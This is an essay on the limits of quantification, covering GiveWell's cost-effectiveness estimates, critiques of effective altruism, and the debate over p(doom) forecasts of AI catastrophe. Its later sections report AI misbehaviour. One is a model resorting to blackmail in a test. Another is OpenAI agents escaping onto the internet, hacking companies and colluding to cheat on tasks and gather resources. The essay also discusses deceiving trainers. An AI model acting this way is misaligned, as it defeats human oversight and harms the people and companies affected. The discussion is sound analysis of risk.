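GiveWell is open about how uncertain the final number is. Its 25th to 75th percentile range for the grant is 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark, so it estimates a more than one-in-four chance that the true figure is below its minimum. In a 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, its staff discussed a programme that had turned out twice as cost-effective as they expected, and one of them called the estimates "pretty noisy".

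### Karnofsky's warning

Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. Most projects do a modest amount of good, so when a rough calculation shows that one is a hundred times better than usual, the likeliest explanation is an error in the calculation. Karnofsky proposed treating the estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior by Bayes' rule. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula is:

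adjusted figure = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior's variance is the square of its standard deviation, and the estimate's variance is the square of its standard error. Suppose the prior for a project's benefit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new estimate puts the benefit at 100. If the estimate's standard error is 1, the adjusted figure is 1 + 99 × 1/2, or 50.5. If the standard error is 50, the adjusted figure is 1 + 99 × 1/2,501, or about 1.04. A donor in the second case should ignore the estimate almost completely.

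The method protects donors from spectacular claims based on weak evidence, but the prior is a judgement. If its standard deviation were 10 instead of 1, the second donor's answer would be 4.8 rather than 1.04. The answer of 50.5 is also odd, because it is almost 50 standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate. Anyone who got such a result should suspect that one of the two was badly wrong, rather than average them.

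### Harms, politics and other omissions

Karnofsky's adjustment deals with errors in measuring a benefit, but it doesn't help if the evaluator has left something out. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, published in Wired in March 2024, the philosopher Leif Wenar argued that aid often does harm, that GiveWell fails to count many well-known harms, and that it should advertise the deaths it believes it has caused as well as the lives it believes it has saved. He also attacked the quality of GiveWell's evidence. A commenter on Arden's (2024) LessWrong post about the essay came away thinking that worryingly large parts of that evidence amounted to a phone call with one of the charity's employees.

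GiveWell has since given some support to the complaint about harms. It recommends New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian parents to have their infants vaccinated. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell reports that it had not given enough attention to what happens when the payments stop, and that counting this lowers the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30% in new states. This was a real omission, but GiveWell could correct it by adding a line to its spreadsheet. Wenar's demand for two separate totals is harder to meet this way, because subtracting deaths caused from deaths averted assumes that saving one person makes up for killing another, which many people would deny.

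Alice Crary, also a philosopher, objects to the whole approach in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*. She thinks effective altruists try to take a "god's eye" view, detached from anyone's particular attachments and sensibilities. She draws on a group of women philosophers at Oxford, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who allowed that some values are objective but can be recognised only by people with the right sensitivity. On this view, someone who tries to judge without that sensitivity reads their existing moral position into a supposedly neutral one.

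Crary also denies that there is always a fact about what does the "most good". Suppose a man owes his neighbour $500 and could send it to a malaria charity instead. An effective altruist might say that he should repay the debt even though this does less good. Crary would say that if repaying is right, the result is not morally worse in any way, because benevolence is one part of morality and so can't be the standard for judging the rest.

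The charge that effective altruists hide their moral choices behind a neutral standpoint doesn't fit GiveWell's weights well, since GiveWell publishes them and says there is no one correct approach. It fits the movement's slogans better. Crary (2024) points out that "reason" and "evidence" sound like things nobody could oppose, but in practice effective altruists use them to mean randomised trials and the measures used in welfare economics, so a person can value evidence and still reject that programme. But Crary offers little help to a funder who must choose between two good uses for $276 million, and people with well-developed moral sensibilities will disagree about that choice too.

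Crary's political objection is that effective altruists favour results they can measure. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA group, gave its top two ratings to nine organisations. Eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident about the short-term effects of such reforms than about the long-term effects of changing the system. Crary fears that supporting these reforms strengthens the industry that causes the suffering. The ratings alone can't show that she is right, because the reforms may have been the better choice.

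Jennifer Rubenstein's *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* is more sympathetic. The money that trains one guide dog in the United States could prevent five hundred people in a poor country from going blind. When differences are that large, even crude measurements are useful. She also thinks effective altruists could fix a simple bias towards measurable results by backing more long shots. She worries more about their habit of thinking about individual welfare rather than power, exploitation and injustice. She doesn't conclude that they should fund more campaigns, since outsiders who campaign in other people's countries can be meddling illegitimately.

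On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, some critics call a similar fault "positivism". They complain that members treat whatever can't be measured as an inferior kind of knowledge, and so avoid problems such as the decay of democratic institutions. Others complain of "economism", the overuse of ideas from economics, especially expected value. For example, a bet that is equally likely to multiply a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 has an expected gain of 5%. But one win and one loss leave him with 90% of his original money, and if he keeps staking everything he will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. This is a good reason not to maximise expected wealth when losses compound. The objection is weaker for a funder who spreads money over many separate grants, because the failure of one doesn't shrink the others.

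### Self-taught experts

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) looked at how effective altruists use their numbers. They combined three studies they had begun separately, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety and related movements. The studies drew on documents and 177 interviews with scientists, officials, funders and activists, and the researchers then did 40 more interviews. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks effective altruism can do for ethics in practice what the scientific revolution did for knowledge.

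They found that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving, but that many of the people making the rankings had taught themselves the subject. Max Dalton, who later led the Centre for Effective Altruism, had no experience of tropical diseases when he assessed research on them for an EA group. He counted malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS as "neglected", although specialists had coined the label to distinguish other diseases from those three. A critic in the cultured-meat field complained of outsiders "making some little, tiny equation that supposedly justifies how good their spending is".

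Effective altruists often shared these doubts. One interviewee called big expected values "kind of like magic numbers". Animal Charity Evaluators said its own cost-effectiveness calculation for New Harvest, a cultured-meat group, was too speculative, though it had given the group its second-highest rating. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that measures that look rigid leave plenty of room for intuition and personal values.

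That finding weakens the objection that effective altruists ignore whatever they can't measure, but it strengthens the worry about borrowed trappings, the second of Haack's signs. If effective altruists decide by intuition and write the equation afterwards, the equation is mostly for show. The interviews can't show how often this happens, or whether specialists would have spent the money better.

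### Chappell's defence

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), Richard Yetter Chappell defends the idea that people should try to do more good rather than less with whatever they give. He argues that if a bias towards measurable results is harmful, anyone trying to do the most good has a reason to correct it. Effective altruists also don't have to rely on trials. If civil rights campaigns have greatly improved societies in the past, that is evidence for similar campaigns today.

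From this he argues that people who want systemic change face a dilemma. If their total evidence supports the view that systemic change is a better bet than malaria nets, EA principles favour it. If it doesn't, they have no grounds for preferring it.

Chappell also has a good answer to the complaint that prioritising means abandoning people. The head of Oxfam GB said that his charity shouldn't work only where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell supposes that the money needed to educate 100 children there could educate 1,000 in Bangladesh. Some children go without schooling either way, but helping the South Sudanese children leaves out 900 more.

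The dilemma works against critics who agree that the best action is the one with the greatest expected benefit, but not against Crary, who rejects that standard. Someone who thinks her country owes reparations for a past injustice needn't believe that paying them would do more good than buying bed nets. Chappell allows for this. He says a person could meet special obligations of justice first and give effectively afterwards. But then EA's measurements settle only how to be benevolent, and the donor still has to decide how much money is available for that.

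Rubenstein and Chappell disagree less than they seem to. She judges EA as a movement, by all its regular effects, intended or not. He defends its principles and sets aside how well actual effective altruists follow them. The principles could give effective altruists an excellent reason to correct a bias that the movement still fails to correct.

### When stating the number helps

The best reply to most of these critics is that nobody can avoid such value judgements. A donor who pays for a guide dog rather than eye surgery abroad has made a trade-off, even if she never thinks about it. GiveWell publishes its trade-offs, and anyone who dislikes them can enter different weights in an online tool. If GiveWell had not published both figures, critics could not point out that the weight it gives a child rose from 48 to over 100. If a donor who relied on intuition changed her mind by as much, probably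 neither she nor anyone else would notice.

This reply works well for people who have a trade-off in mind, whether or not they state it, but some people have none. When IDinsight tested its survey again in Kenya in 2025, about a quarter of respondents said that no number of people receiving cash would persuade them to give up saving one more child. When it asked about access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to name a number. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* suggests that these people may have deep moral convictions or may simply reject the question. Either way, a weight of 100 or 134 doesn't reveal an unstated judgement of theirs. Those who refused to trade a child's life for cash would presumably still agree with GiveWell's choice of nets over cash, but not with its reason.

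The reply is also weaker for things that have no number. GiveWell's main weights cover death, ill health and consumption, and GiveWell admits that they may miss important benefits of contraception, such as greater autonomy. They also leave out what people are owed. A reader can change a weight she disagrees with, but she may not notice that something is missing.

Publishing a judgement doesn't help much, either, if nobody can find it. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, GiveWell says that its main model for nets had grown to 225 lines. It says complexity made its models hard to understand and criticise, and had probably led to at least two errors. GiveWell had also assumed in its models that nets avert 0.75 indirect deaths for each direct one, but that water chlorination averts more than 2, without checking whether the difference was plausible.

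## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe science or only its appearance?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

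People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Two days later, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute described it as a 25% chance of human extinction.

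### What listeners hear

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold complains that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate. Gold contrasts Hubinger with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who had earlier outbreaks to study, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold thinks AI poses serious risks, but wants researchers to warn people without making up a probability. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk 2026) calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold doesn't use the word "scientism", but he is describing one of Haack's signs of it, borrowing the trappings of science.

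Hubinger could reply that a credence is a statement of belief, not a measurement. He wrote "I personally think", and ">10%" is hardly a precise figure. It is also more informative than "AI could kill all humans", because "could" covers everything from one chance in a million to near certainty. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for numbers and deadlines because their vague predictions made it hard to hold them to account. So the number has some use, unlike Abrahamson's formula for crime.

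Gold's point about the audience still holds despite this reply. According to Axios, people inside an AI lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside take it as something like a warning from Boeing's head of safety of a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A researcher with an impressive title can't control how people interpret the figure, but he can tell them that nobody calculated it.

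### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasters normally earn trust by answering many questions and waiting for the results. If a forecaster gives a 17% chance to each of several hundred events, and about 17% of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Scoring rules also reward her for being confident when she is right. One of them, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One score is mostly luck, but over hundreds of questions the better forecasters stand out. Tetlock calls the best ones superforecasters.

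Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction. Nobody would be left to do the scoring if it happened, and survival would barely separate the forecasters. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and another at 1%, they put the chance of survival at 90% and 99%. By Bayes' rule, surviving the decade would favour the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1.

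A forecaster's good record on other questions gives only limited support to her estimate of AI catastrophe. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that superforecasters earn their records on questions with short deadlines and many similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which was better. The second forecaster could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor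 of ten thousand without her record revealing it.

### Multiplying six guesses

Some people try to ground their estimate by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps. Suppose there are six: companies build AI that is more capable than people, they let it act with little supervision, its goals differ from ours, nobody notices in time, it becomes too powerful to stop, and it kills everyone. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 60% each, it is about 5%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step deserves 80% or 60%, but the choice changes the result more than fivefold.

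The result also depends on how someone divides up the problem. If there are other routes to catastrophe, the product is too low. A pessimist could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. At 80% each, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The multiplication is correct in both cases, but each result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Still, listing the steps can show two people exactly where they disagree, which they can't learn by comparing a p(doom) of 5% with one of 74%.

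### Is a guess good enough for a government?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of AI extinction to justify restricting people's freedom. They argue that a government owes people a justification for such restrictions, and they don't think anyone can justify a specific probability. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful.

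A forecaster can try to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as car insurers do for accidents, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI. She can also try to estimate it from theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can estimate the risk of one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. No one has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

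Their main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

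Molly Hickman replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can track who is usually right about AI progress. She added that probabilities work well alongside scenario planning. Her argument is a good defence of forecasting AI progress but a weaker defence of forecasting extinction, because nobody can build up a record of predicting extinction correctly.

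### Charts, politics and the purpose of a forecast

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, makes a more political objection. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he argues that people who predict the end of the world now use charts, numbers and simulations to give their predictions an "illusory objectivity". His precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, a report from the 1970s that used a computer model called World3 to support warnings about overpopulation. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, who calls mathematical risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris". On this view, once experts have made a decision technical, other people can't take part in it, even if it will change their lives and depends mainly on what they value.

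This criticism fits an elaborate forecast better than it fits Hubinger's post. No one needs technical training to dispute an estimate worded as "I personally think", and in September the number had the opposite effect from the one Jasanoff fears. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for his colleagues. But the concern would be serious if officials ever set rules according to whether an official p(doom) is above or below 5%, because people who can't follow the modelling would have little say.

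Recht also says that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which includes an ending where an AI exterminates humanity, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they are compiled from what engineers and executives say they want to build. He is right that a company with enough money can make its own predictions come true, but that is a reason to take forecasts of AI progress more seriously, since design documents are quite a good guide to what will be built.

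In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford questions the purpose of such forecasts. He says that people sometimes make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and that even an accurate prediction can be useless. He cites a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Similarly, someone who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses, hacking or something else. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

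### Can anything count against the argument?

A probability can be a guess and still have a good argument behind it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without being able to control what goals the systems end up with, much as evolution produced humans who like ice cream, and that a superintelligence with alien goals would kill us in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book offers parables instead of evidence and makes no predictions that could be proved wrong before it is too late, and they call this "more theology than science".

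Barnett and colleagues examine six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say all six look human rather than alien. When an AI system behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it was trained to seem friendly, so its friendliness is very weak evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies is plotting to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

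The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody trained the colleague to bring in cookies. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving trainers over a long period, may appear only in very capable systems. If so, the lack of evidence today doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support it either, and someone more than 95% sure of doom needs a lot of evidence. Another reader noted that a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too, so the argument doesn't depend on AI being alien.

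*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, describes how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet that spring and hacked other companies in July, and how groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are evidence against the view that AI systems would simply stay under control. They do little to settle the dispute about alien goals, since humans also cheat and grab resources. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they had said in advance which behaviour would count against their view.

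Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on the label "theology", though, and Haack lists a preoccupation with what counts as science among the signs of scientism. They also make a better objection, that such a confident claim needs more evidence.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, who defended science's reach against charges of scientism in a 2013 essay, thinks people who warn of AI catastrophe are not scientific enough. In a 2023 comment that Marginal Revolution published as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he called their discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He accused them of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. This is nearly the reverse of a charge of scientism, because he thinks they trust abstract reasoning too much and do too little observation and experiment.

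In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thought debates reward clever put-downs and bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about who persuades an audience. He said they were both rationalists who agree on almost everything, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He argued, among other things, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be increased without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by "observation and experimentation".

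Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that his case relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He also notes that the models that are best at translation tend to be best at sonnets and at forecasting politics, so their abilities seem to rise together.

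He then went through Pinker's record. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, he guessed that larger versions wouldn't overcome such failures, but GPT-4 could easily do the sum. In 2023 he said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time Alexander replied, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

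This poor record is a good reason to trust Pinker's predictions about AI's abilities less. It has less bearing on his point about experiments. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so an AI can make astonishing progress in mathematics and still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial. A highly intelligent AI also won't necessarily want to kill anyone.

Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI causing human extinction between one in five and one in three. That range is too wide to count as false precision, though the estimate may have other faults.

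### Forecasts that can fail

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried several ways to get the kind of verifiable predictions Pinker prefers. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about nearer events whose answers ought to change people's minds about AI risk. Suppose a forecaster has a p(doom) of 20%, which she says would rise to 35% if some warning sign appeared by 2030 and fall to 10% if it didn't. To be consistent, she must give the warning sign a 40% chance, since 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. In 2030, other people can check that forecast and see whether she changes her mind as she said she would, but they still can't check the 35% or the 10%.

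In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Every week, several leading AI models search the web and estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters are common enough to test some of the forecasts. According to Harford, the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause is 8.5% by 2050. A panel of human experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

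These figures conflict with Hubinger's. Extinction would kill more than a billion people, so he must think a disaster that kills at least a billion is at least as likely as extinction. This means a chance of more than 10% by 2036, at least twice the models' figures for 2050.

The models' record doesn't settle who is right. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They have been weaker on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if one party won, and the experts he spoke to thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at these. Causal questions are even harder. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a slump after its victory doesn't show that the party caused it. Researchers are testing the models on the computer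 game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Forecasters of both kinds also keep underestimating AI. Last summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, in 2026. An OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, and a mathematician at Anthropic has proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been furthest behind, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. If danger rises with capability, AIRO's figures may be too low for the same reason, though a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve may still be wrong about what it will do.

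### A bad estimate of a risk that may be large

Many critics don't claim the risk is small. Gold calls it serious, and *Not Even Wrong* ends by urging researchers to test specific claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. Showing that an estimate of 10% is unfounded does not justify an estimate of 0.1%. The investor Marc Andreessen puts his p(doom) at zero, which is at least as badly supported as Hubinger's figure.

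Anyone who thinks the risk is small needs a separate argument. Narayanan and Kapoor offer part of one. They say people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates up. The computer scientist Cal Newport offers another in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, though he thinks they can do great harm without doing so. The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that he knows of no knockdown argument for their view.

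Some critics suspect that AI companies benefit from fear of AI catastrophe, but that wouldn't explain why academics share the fear. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere and widespread, but the probabilities it collected are still guesses.

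Governments have to decide whether to act before better estimates are available. *Not Even Wrong* sensibly recommends cheap, reversible measures and rules that take effect when observable harms reach a set level, but officials still need some idea of which dangers are likely enough to prepare for. A rough range is sometimes enough. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of extinction and cost a thousandth of what extinction would destroy. By expected value, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and Hubinger's 10% are both above that threshold, so officials who accepted the other assumptions wouldn't have to choose between the two estimates.

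If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can justify almost any precaution, as it does for someone who counts all the people who might ever live. The "halve" in the example is also a guess. The people the rule would restrict, such as developers forbidden to release their models, could fairly ask for a better reason.
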